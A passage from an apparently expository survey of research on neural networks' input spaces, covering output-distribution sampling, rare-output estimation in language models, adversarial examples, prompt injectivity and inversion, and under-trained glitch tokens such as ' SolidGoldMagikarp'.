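With a trained image classifier, the walk gets stuck if it changes pixels at random, because almost every change turns static into slightly different static. Liu and colleagues therefore chose pixels using a method from an existing sampler, Gibbs-with-Gradients. Their sampler uses a gradient to estimate how much changing each pixel would raise or lower the logit. It combines these estimates with the slope of S to identify changes that would lead towards rarer outputs, and proposes those more often. S is a histogram and has no slope, so the researchers interpolate between its bins.

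The factor q(x|x′)/q(x′|x) in the acceptance rule corrects for uneven proposals, which would otherwise distort the count. If the sampler is more likely to propose a change than its reverse, this factor is below 1 and the sampler accepts the change less often.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a small convolutional network that tells 0 from 1 in black-and-white images of 5 × 5 pixels. They also ran the network on all 2^25 possible inputs, and the sampled histogram matched the complete one almost exactly. The network was right on 99.7 per cent of test images, but most possible inputs produced negative logits, which stand for 0, with a broad peak around −5.

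They then trained a similar network on 28 × 28 images with 256 shades of grey, where no complete count is available. The sampler covered logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds. The version that changed pixels at random was still between −55 and −53 after 60 million steps, which took about ten days.

Most of the images in this space have logits near −55, while the test images range from −20 to 12. The researchers estimate that images at −20 are e^2000 (about 10^869) times rarer than those near −55, so uniform sampling would almost certainly never find one. For images at 18, the estimated factor is e^5500, or about 10^2389. That factor is too large, because the whole space has only about 10^1888 images and the sampler found some at 18. The histogram is good evidence that the number of images falls very steeply as logits rise above −55, but not of the exact number at the highest logits.

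Liu and colleagues also collected 200 images for each range of five logits, with 50,000 pixel changes between one image and the next to avoid near-copies. They inspected hundreds and found no recognisable digits, even where the logits matched those of real digits. As the logit rose, more of the images had black backgrounds, so the network may rely heavily on the background. The researchers suspect that the network labels static as 0 because static is slightly closer, pixel by pixel, to the 0s than to the 1s, but they call for more rigorous tests.

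The researchers don't prove that the combined sampler converges, although each of the two methods is proven to converge on its own. Their test for a flat histogram is also loose, because it only requires the gap between the most and least visited bins to be smaller than the average number of visits per bin. One bin can therefore have more than twice as many visits as another. On ResNet-18, a much deeper network with 100 per cent test accuracy, the sampler found logits from about −220 to −33 and then met a sharp drop, so the team had to sample the range from −30 to 20 separately. The run hadn't converged, and they draw no conclusions about how that network's outputs are distributed.

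### Adding human ratings

An output distribution doesn't show whether the outputs are right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, add that information by asking people to rate sampled inputs from each bin. For a network that detects the digit 1, a rating of 1 means that the image clearly shows a 1, and a rating of 0 means that it doesn't. If r(z) is the average rating in the bin with logit z and ρ(z) is the number of inputs in that bin, the *precision* above a threshold λ is

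precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) ÷ Σ ρ(z), with both sums over z ≥ λ.

*Precision* is the share of inputs above the threshold that really show a 1. *Recall* is the share of all real 1s that the network puts above the threshold. Nobody knows how many real 1s the input space contains, but the number is the same for every network, so the sum Σ r(z)ρ(z) is enough to compare two networks' recall.

The precision usually depends mostly on the bin with the most inputs. Suppose a million inputs have logits between 10 and 11 and an average rating of 0, while a thousand have logits between 11 and 12 and an average rating of 0.9. The precision above 10 is 900 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 0.09 per cent, although it is 90 per cent in the higher bin.

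*OmniInput* evaluates networks over the whole input space because their ranking can change with the test set. When the images that weren't 1s were handwritten Japanese characters, a convolutional network scored 93.9 out of 100 and a fully connected one scored 92.0. With a set of handwritten letters and digits instead, the convolutional network scored 79.4 and the other 90.7. The paper found that the convolutional network's precision over the whole input space was almost zero at every threshold. A ResNet trained with added noise did best, and its high-logit images generally looked like noisy 1s. The fully connected network gave high logits to 0s with black and white swapped.

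A later version of the paper extends the method to text. It replaces Wang-Landau sampling with parallel tempering, which runs several random walks with different preferences and lets them exchange inputs. The researchers first checked the method on a toy language model with 10^8 possible inputs, few enough to run them all.

For real language models, the measured output was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for texts the model considers more probable. People rated how understandable the texts were. GPT-2 has more than 10^117 possible inputs of 25 tokens. In the samples from its smallest version, the texts with the lowest scores were the most probable but mostly repeated themselves, such as "grocery stores, restaurants, grocery stores". Texts scoring around 3.5 included readable sentences, and those around 5.5 made much less sense.

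With 100 tokens, the medium-sized GPT-2 did better than the small one, though both had low precision. With 25 tokens, Meta's first Llama model did better than its successor, Llama 2. That comparison covers only short texts within a chosen range of scores, so it is weak evidence about which model is better to use. The ratings also add some uncertainty. When two people rated the same texts, the averages were between 0.19 and 0.26, with a variation of up to 0.05.

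The method was more informative about a classifier that detects positive film reviews. The classifier was 91 per cent accurate on ordinary reviews, but it also gave a strongly positive logit to strings such as "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists". It seems to react to a few positive words, regardless of the words around them.

### Does it matter what a network does with static?

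*OmniInput* argues that a digit classifier's outputs on these images matter, even though nobody will ever show it most of them, because a safe system should behave reasonably on every possible input. For example, a self-driving car might encounter an attack pattern that looks like noise. The paper weights all inputs equally because it assumes no prior knowledge of which ones will occur. It also argues that a network is bad if it gives the same output to digits and non-digits, because someone then has to examine the inputs to tell them apart.

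The attack example is the weaker part of this reply, because an attacker needs only one image that works and can search for it directly. A network could still be attacked even if only one image among 10^1888 were bad. A network that misjudges half of all static may never receive any static in ordinary use, so the test set is a better guide to its error rate there, provided the inputs it receives resemble the test set.

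The argument about shared outputs is stronger, because some systems use the logit to detect unfamiliar inputs. For the convolutional network of Liu and colleagues, a filter that accepted only logits between −20 and 12 would reject most static, which has logits near −55. But it would still accept vastly more non-digits than digits. A logit in that range is therefore poor evidence that an image shows a digit, unless there is some other reason to expect one.

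The journal version of *OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the input space as "internet-scale data" and adds tests on OLMo, another language model. A different response to the objection is to stop weighting all inputs equally and specify how likely each one is.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how often a given token has the highest logit when the prompt is random. They do this separately for each of eight kinds of prompt, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words in random order.

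Rare outputs matter because a model may answer far more prompts in use than it was trained on. If one prompt in a billion triggers a harmful output, a service that receives a billion prompts a day will produce about one harmful output a day on average. Wu and Hilton add that an accidental or deliberate change in the kind of prompts a model receives can make a rare output much more common.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. To find the true probability of each output token, it ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model and kind of prompt. It then picked tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and gave each estimation method about 65,500 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce the most common of these tokens 0.66 times on average,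 and the rarest 0.00007 times.

Two of their methods use *importance sampling*. They draw prompts from a different distribution, under which the model outputs the target token more often, then correct for the change. If a prompt that produces the token is a thousand times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. One method uses gradients to adjust the probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

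The other two methods work without searching for prompts. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final hidden state into its component in a direction that favours the target token and the remainder. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real hidden states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would output the target, and it is biased if the two parts aren't independent.

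The table gives the average loss, which depends on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
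| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because a search for inputs can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, one in 2^256.

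### Later estimates for language models

The loss in the table is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance sampling methods often returned. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and a new estimation method that works on hidden states:

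1. Start with a large set of hidden states and score each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit.
2. Discard the hidden states with the lowest scores, and copy the rest to replace them.
3. Move the copies around at random, without letting their scores fall below the cut-off.
4. Repeat with higher cut-offs until the target has the highest logit, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

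If half survive each time, 30 rounds are enough to reach a probability of about one in a billion.

On the same three models, the new method's estimates were centred closer to the true values than QLD's but were more scattered. With roughly equal penalties for errors in both directions, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer one. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it did better when underestimates were penalised heavily. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse.

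Both methods can produce hidden states that no actual prompt would give, so their estimates may include outputs from those states. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for rare outputs. An output with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of 48 per cent.

Other recent work fixes the prompt and estimates how often a model's randomly sampled replies are harmful, so it measures the randomness in choosing tokens rather than the spread of outputs over inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that, for most prompts, importance sampling with 1,000 replies per prompt agreed with plain sampling with 10,000. Parulekar and Liu explain that this method changes the model's hidden states to make harmful replies more common, then reweights the replies to match the original model. They also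 describe a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues that uses extreme value statistics to forecast how risks grow from a small test to large-scale use.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events without needing a second, more dangerous model. They pause at intervals while the model is writing replies, use its hidden states to pick out the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in the rare event, and shift sampling toward those. In tests on small and large language models, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

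## When do different inputs give the same result?

An output distribution counts the inputs that share an output, but it doesn't show how those inputs are related. They could be small variations on one image or pictures of different things. Both the count and the relationship depend on whether one compares labels, activity inside the network or generated text.

### Do images with the same label form one region?

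In the eight-input network, the three inputs with the output (1,0) formed three separate clusters. A class in an image classifier could also be a scatter of isolated clusters, or all its images could belong to one. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, investigated this by looking for paths between pairs of images. They used CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Their search works like this:

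1. Average the two images to get the midpoint between them.
2. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, make the smallest change that restores the original one.
3. Sample points along the straight lines from the midpoint to each image. If they all have the right label, stop.
4. Otherwise, repeat the process on each half of the path.

The team tried 1,000 pairs of images in each of three tests. In the first, both images were photographs with the same label. In the second, one was an *adversarial example*, a photograph of something else altered slightly so that the network gave it the same label as the other image. In the third, one was random noise, altered in the same way. The search found a path for every pair.

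The straight line between two ordinary photographs stayed inside the class about 80 per cent of the time. Mixtures of five or more photographs usually fell outside it. The regions are therefore not convex, because a convex region contains every mixture of its members.

The shape of the boundaries helps to explain why straight lines work so often. In a smaller network for 32 × 32 colour images, Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 directions in which the boundaries between classes curve most. Changes in these directions alter the label most easily. An image of this size has 3,072 values, so a random change of length 1 should have a component of length about √(200/3,072), or 0.26, within those directions. The measured length was 0.25 for random changes, 0.64 for adversarial changes and 0.10 for the difference between two images. A straight line between two images therefore mostly avoids the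 sensitive directions.

The search doesn't prove that each class is connected, because it checks only sampled points, and a thin strip of another class could lie between two of them. For a network built only from ReLU units, one could check every point on a line, because the line crosses a finite number of linear regions and each logit changes at a constant rate within a region. Even then, the result would apply only to the pairs tested. If 0.3 per cent of pairs had no path between them, a sample of 1,000 pairs would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The search might also never sample an isolated cluster far from any photograph, altered photograph or altered noise.

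### Paths on which the network stays confident

A shared label is a weak condition, because the most probable of 1,000 classes may still have a low probability. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set the stricter condition that the loss stay at or below 0.001 along the whole path between two inputs, which means the class has a probability of at least 99.9 per cent throughout.

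They worked with GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. For each pair of images, they ran 1,000 points from the straight line between them through the network and picked the point with the highest loss. They then adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce the loss. They allowed only changes at right angles to the line, so the point couldn't move towards either end. The adjusted image looked almost the same, with no pixel changing by more than 1 to 5 per cent of the image's maximum value. If the loss was still too high somewhere on the path through the adjusted point, they repeated the process there. They found a low-loss path for every example they tried, including adversarial ones.

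Paths to adversarial examples had more bends. Vrabel and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of photographs with 5,000 pairs in which one image was adversarial. The lowest probability of the class along the straight line between the two images had a median of 17 per cent for pairs of photographs and 0.25 per cent for adversarial pairs. They used this difference to detect attacks on small images. Their detector was 93.7 per cent accurate against one of the more advanced attacks, compared with 86.8 per cent for the best earlier detector. Against a simple attack, it was only 69.8 per cent accurate, compared with 99.6 per cent for the best earlier detector.

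The team also found a path of four straight segments in an untrained network. They conjecture that such paths exist mainly because the input space has so many dimensions. Suppose we divide the space into cubes so small that the output hardly varies within each one, and connect two neighbouring cubes if their outputs fall in the same narrow range. Each input to the eight-input network had only three neighbours, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so each cube has 301,056 neighbours. If each neighbour matched independently with a probability of 0.1 per cent, a cube would have about 300 matching neighbours, and the chance of having none would be around 10^−131.

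Outputs of neighbouring cubes are not independent in a real network, so this is not a proof. Vrabel and colleagues expect the dependence to make connections more likely. If they are right, finding that a class is connected is little evidence of what the network has learned, since a network with random weights would give the same result.

### From a goose to a terrier

A path can also lead to an image of something else entirely. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, start with a photograph of one thing, such as a goose, and move towards a photograph of another, such as a Scottish terrier. Throughout, they keep the network confident that it is looking at a goose:

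1. Calculate the difference between the current image and the terrier.
2. Remove the part of this difference that would change the network's confidence in "goose".
3. Take a small step in the direction that remains.
4. Make a tiny correction to raise the confidence, because the step may have lowered it slightly.
5. Repeat until the image is close to the terrier, and stop early if the confidence drops too far.

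The second step removes only one direction out of 150,528, so the image can almost always keep moving toward the terrier. The final image looks like the terrier, but the network still labels it "goose" with high confidence.

The researchers applied the method to about 1,000 photographs with five targets each. They tested two versions of both ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a standard one and one with *adversarial training*, in which the network also learns the correct labels of adversarial examples. The table's last column gives the root-mean-square pixel difference between the final image and the target, as a share of the full brightness range.

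| Network | Confidence in original photograph | Average on straight line to final image | Average across triangle | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 96% | 56% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 88% | 93% | 83% | 2.9% |
| DeiT-S | 85% | 94% | 68% | 1.1% |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 76% | 73% | 59% | 4.6% |

The search can follow a curved path, but the network's confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the original goose photograph to the final image. With several targets, these lines form a star centred on the goose photograph. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that the star may have as many arms as there are images in all the other classes, though they tested only five arms per photograph.

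The star is only part of the region where the network is confident. In another test with 1,000 pairs, they made ordinary adversarial examples for a class and drew straight lines from them to real members of that class. The network was confident at both ends, but its median confidence fell almost to zero in between. This agrees with the high barriers that Vrabel and colleagues measured. The two images in a pair can still belong to the same cluster, because a bent path may connect them.

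Each triangle in the table has the original photograph at one corner and two final images at the others. For ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the average confidence inside the triangles from 56 to 83 per cent. This training is meant to stop tiny changes to an image from altering its label, but here it also made the network more confident about mixtures of unrelated pictures. DeiT-S didn't show the same increase.

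### Identical logits and matching inner activity

Balasubramanian and colleagues tracked the probability of one class. Two images collide in a stronger sense if they have the same logits for all 1,000 classes. Some such collisions are unavoidable, because any continuous function that turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000 must give the same result for some different inputs. The important question is whether the colliding images look alike.

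Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that images with the same logits needn't look alike. They built a network that turns each image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, and that can also run backwards to turn a list into an image. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first.

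The network misclassified 29.5 per cent of test images, about the same as standard networks of the time, so the effect didn't come from a poor classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues also tested ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards. They used gradient descent to adjust an image until its logits approximately matched those of an unrelated image, and the adjusted image again looked like the original.

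"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces networks' tendency to give the same result for meaningfully different images to the standard training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. The paper demonstrates this with images of handwritten digits, each with one added pixel whose position gives away the answer. An ordinary ResNet made no errors in training, but got 73.8 per cent of test images wrong when the pixel was removed.

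As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to guess the label from the numbers that the first one ignores, and penalised the network when the guesses were good. The penalty reduced the reversible network's error rate without the extra pixel from 57.1 per cent after ordinary training to 34.7 per cent, but the network still depended heavily on the pixel.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for different inputs that match at a network's inner layers. In the study of perception, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same colour. A *model metamer* is an input that produces nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a natural image or sound does.

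The researchers make a matching input by starting with random noise and adjusting it by gradient descent until it produces the same activity as the original input at a chosen stage of the network. They accept the result only if the match is much closer than for random pairs of natural inputs and the network gives both inputs the same label. A match at one stage carries through to every later stage, because each stage receives its information from the one before. Earlier stages can still differ, so more inputs can share the same activity deeper in the network.

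People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early stages, but for the latest stages of all ten standard vision networks their accuracy was close to the 6 per cent expected from guessing. Two speech networks gave a similar result. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise, although the networks recognised them as well as they recognised the originals.

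The starting point and the target both affect what these searches find. Balasubramanian and colleagues steer towards a picture of a terrier and get one. Feather and colleagues start from noise, and their result often still looks like noise. Both searches show that such inputs exist in the preimage, but not how common they are.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though not as easy as natural images. Whether other networks could recognise a metamer also predicted well whether people could. This suggests that many of the matches come from quirks of a particular network rather than the task.

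### Why prompts almost never share a hidden state

An image can change gradually into another, but prompts form a finite list of separate inputs. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues considers which weights would make two prompts collide:

1. Pick two prompts. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their hidden states at the last token when the network has weights θ. The prompts collide if h(θ) = 0.
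2. Show that h is *real-analytic*, which means that near any point it equals a power series, a kind of endless polynomial. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. Rule out the first possibility by finding one set of weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ at an early token, for example, an attention head can focus almost entirely on that token and copy it to the last position.
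4. Do the same for every pair of prompts up to the maximum length. There are finitely many pairs, so the weights that cause any collision still have no volume in total.

Training normally starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, so the chance of starting with a collision is zero.

A single unit shows why the second step needs smooth functions. Suppose the unit multiplies an input of either 1 or 2 by a weight w. With the ReLU rule, both inputs give 0 for every negative w, so half of all possible weights cause a collision. GPT-2 uses a smooth rule called GELU, which multiplies a number x by the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. With GELU, the two inputs collide only when w is 0 or about −0.51. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 language models they surveyed use real-analytic rules.

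The question is harder for ReLU layers with continuous inputs. Froese and colleagues use a known test: such a layer is injective if, in every linear region, the weights of the active units are enough to determine all the inputs. Biases don't affect the answer, so we can set them to zero. A unit that is active for one input is then inactive for its opposite, except for inputs exactly on a boundary. An injective layer therefore needs at least twice as many units as inputs. Having enough units doesn't guarantee injectivity, and Froese and colleagues prove that checking for injectivity is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, no method can settle every case in time polynomial in the layer's size.

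### Why training doesn't create collisions

Training could still cause a collision if it drove many different starting weights to the same bad setting. A step of gradient descent changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. With one weight and a loss of θ²/2, each step multiplies θ by 1 − η. A step with η = 0.5 halves the width of a range of starting weights, while a step with η = 1 sends every starting weight to zero.

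Nikolaou and colleagues assume step sizes between 0 and 1 and show that the factor by which a training step scales volume is also real-analytic and isn't zero everywhere. That factor can therefore be zero only on a set of measure zero, so a step can't squeeze a region of possible weights into a set with no volume. The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps, whichever training examples each step uses.

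In the one-weight example, the weight is still not zero after 100 halvings, but it is about 10^30 times smaller than at the start. Two hidden states can likewise differ but be extremely close. The proof doesn't rule this out, so it is important to measure the distances.

Von Strauss extends the proof to every layer and to other smooth training methods, including Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent. The extended proof doesn't cover gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, or training with low-precision numbers. Both are common, and von Strauss considers their effect on injectivity an open problem. Someone can also create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The model then can't distinguish prompts that differ only in which of the two tokens they use.

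### The closest prompts found so far

Nikolaou and colleagues drew their 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two other text collections and a set of Python programs. They treated a distance below 10^−6 as a collision. The table shows the smallest distance between any two prompts in four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
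| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest of these distances is 1,000 times the threshold. The distances grow with depth, possibly because the hidden states also get larger. Von Strauss found that hidden states grew this way in other models, and that after adjusting for their size, the separation between prompts stayed roughly the same from layer to layer.

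Nikolaou and colleagues then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, extended each one with every token in the vocabulary, and compared the results. For the model Gemma 3 1B, they compared about 34 billion pairs per prompt, or 343 billion in all, and again found no collisions. In Llama and Mistral, most of the closest pairs were pieces of Python code that differed only in the number of blank lines at the end.

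These searches cover a tiny fraction of the input space. GPT-2 has about 10^9628 pairs of full-length prompts, so testing billions of them can't rule out a collision elsewhere. The tests show that the results for ordinary prompts stay well apart on real computers, which the proof alone doesn't establish.

The separation is large enough to recover a prompt from its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, works from left to right. At each position it tries possible tokens, in an order guided by gradients, until one produces the observed hidden state. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, it needs at most about a million trials, although there are 10^94 possible prompts of that length. In a test with 100 prompts, SipIt recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with over an hour for trying tokens in random order.

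SipIt needs the hidden states at every position. The proof implies that the hidden state at the last position is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't offer an efficient way to use it alone.

### Rounded weights and rounded hidden states

Many people run language models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues measured the smallest last-layer distances again after rounding the weights of three models.

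| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.281 | 6.597 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.748 | 2.692 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.368 | 20.956 | 8.780 |

Rounding caused no collisions, and the smallest distances grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper's full-precision minimum for Llama is 1.274 here but 0.620 in the earlier comparison. As further evidence, SipIt recovered all 50 prompts from versions of Llama and Mistral with 4-bit weights, trying less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary per token on average.

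This is compatible with von Strauss's finding of collisions at 4 bits, because von Strauss rounded the hidden states, while Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that can still give each prompt its own hidden state, whereas rounding the hidden states moves nearby ones to the same grid point, as the rounding layer did with aircraft readings.

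Long prompts leave less room for such rounding. Von Strauss divided the distance between two hidden states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ. For the pairs that were hardest to separate, this ratio fell as prompts became longer. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest undivided distance rises with prompt length at first and then levels off. Both findings can hold because longer prompts can differ at more positions.

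### Different hidden states, same next word

Many prompts lead to the same next word, even if almost every prompt has its own hidden state, because the software keeps only the token with the highest logit and discards most of the information. All the hidden states for which "dog" has the highest logit produce "dog", however far apart they are.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with prompts designed to have the same answer. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so the next token was always "dog". They also wrote translation exercises and sums that differed only in the symbol before the answer, such as a colon or an arrow. The table gives the smallest distance between last-layer hidden states in each test.

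| Model | Fox sentence | Translation | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.227 | 4.202 | 8.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.494 | 2.348 | 4.362 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.913 | 17.328 | 37.262 |

All of these distances are millions of times the collision threshold. They are also larger than the smallest last-layer distances among the 100,000 ordinary prompts, so sharing an answer didn't bring the hidden states unusually close together.

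Two prompts that both continue with "dog" may lead to different text after it, because the model can still use the earlier passage through its hidden states.

### Similar answers from different models

Replies can also be nearly the same without matching word for word, even when software picks tokens at random. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Hivemind* using about 26,000 questions with no single right answer, all from real users. They used numerical representations of each text's meaning to compare repeated replies from the same model and replies from different models.

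In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 replies to a request for a metaphor about time. Most of the 1,250 replies compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. An exact comparison would count two river metaphors as different outputs if they differed by a single comma, so counting distinct texts can greatly overstate how many different ideas the models produce.

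## Which language-model inputs did training leave uncovered?

Different prompts nearly always produce different hidden states, but training doesn't prepare a model equally well for all of them. Nobody can run every possible prompt, but a vocabulary is small enough to test one token at a time. If a token hardly ever appeared in the training text, its embedding (the list of numbers representing it) stays close to its random starting value, so every prompt containing that token includes an input the model was barely trained on.

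### Tokens that GPT models couldn't repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, clustered the embeddings of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same strange strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (many tokens begin with a space). These tokens were also among the closest to the average embedding. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat them, it returned "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second. A version of GPT-3 responded to similar requests with excuses such as "I can't hear you", and sometimes with insults.

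They then tested the whole vocabulary:

1. They asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and discarded those it repeated correctly, which left a few thousand.
2. They gave ChatGPT the remaining tokens in lists of 50 and asked it to copy each list, which left 374.
3. They sorted these into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT turned into "website".

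The 133 tokens make up only 0.26 per cent of the vocabulary, but about 93 per cent of all possible 1,024-token sequences contain at least one of them. Almost all of those sequences are gibberish, however.

In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave three smaller models examples of text being copied and then a new string to copy. GPT-J is an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary.

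| Model | 85 strange tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models copied random letters and digits easily, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the failures. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several common tokens, but it encodes " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single rare one.

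### How a vocabulary acquires unused tokens

Developers choose a model's vocabulary before training, often using different text from the text they train the model on. A reader who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of its strings to r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, so their usernames were probably common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to become tokens, while the more carefully filtered training text left out most of those comments.

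Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, built a token for the username " TheNitromeFan" from shorter tokens, including " TheNitrome". It kept " TheNitrome" but uses the longer token whenever the full username appears.

### A systematic search

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a search that works on any model with public weights and a vocabulary built by merging:

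1. Convert each token to text and tokenize the text again. If a different token comes back, no ordinary text produces the original one, so leave it out. Also leave out tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining tokens by signs in their embeddings that they had little training.
3. Test the top 2 per cent with three prompts designed to make the model repeat the token. Count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 per cent throughout.

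The second step depends on how the model stores its embeddings. Many models have two for each token, one for the token as input and one for calculating its logit. The input embedding normally gets a learning signal only when the token appears in the text. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the input embedding of an unused token gradually approaches zero. A short input embedding is therefore the first sign that training didn't cover a token.

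The output embedding changes at every step, because the model always scores the whole vocabulary. Tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, and call the result u. They then compute the cosine distance of every other output embedding e from u:

distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (|e| |u|)

This is 0 if e and u point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Only the second sign is available for models that use the same embedding for input and output, such as GPT-2.

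The researchers checked their method on OLMo, a model with public training data. Both signs closely followed how often each token had appeared in training. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens with the prompts confirmed 191 as under-trained, and the top 2 per cent had already included more than nine-tenths of them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
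| GPT-J | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The best evidence on why tokens end up under-trained comes from models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text collection used to build its tokenizer, and it has only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses almost the same vocabulary but was trained on other text, and it has 178. Similarly, GPT-J has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J but didn't meet the strict test in GPT-2.

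But different text isn't the only cause. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens. The count for Qwen is probably too low, because 83 per cent of the tokens tested were confirmed, which suggests there are more just outside the top 2 per cent.

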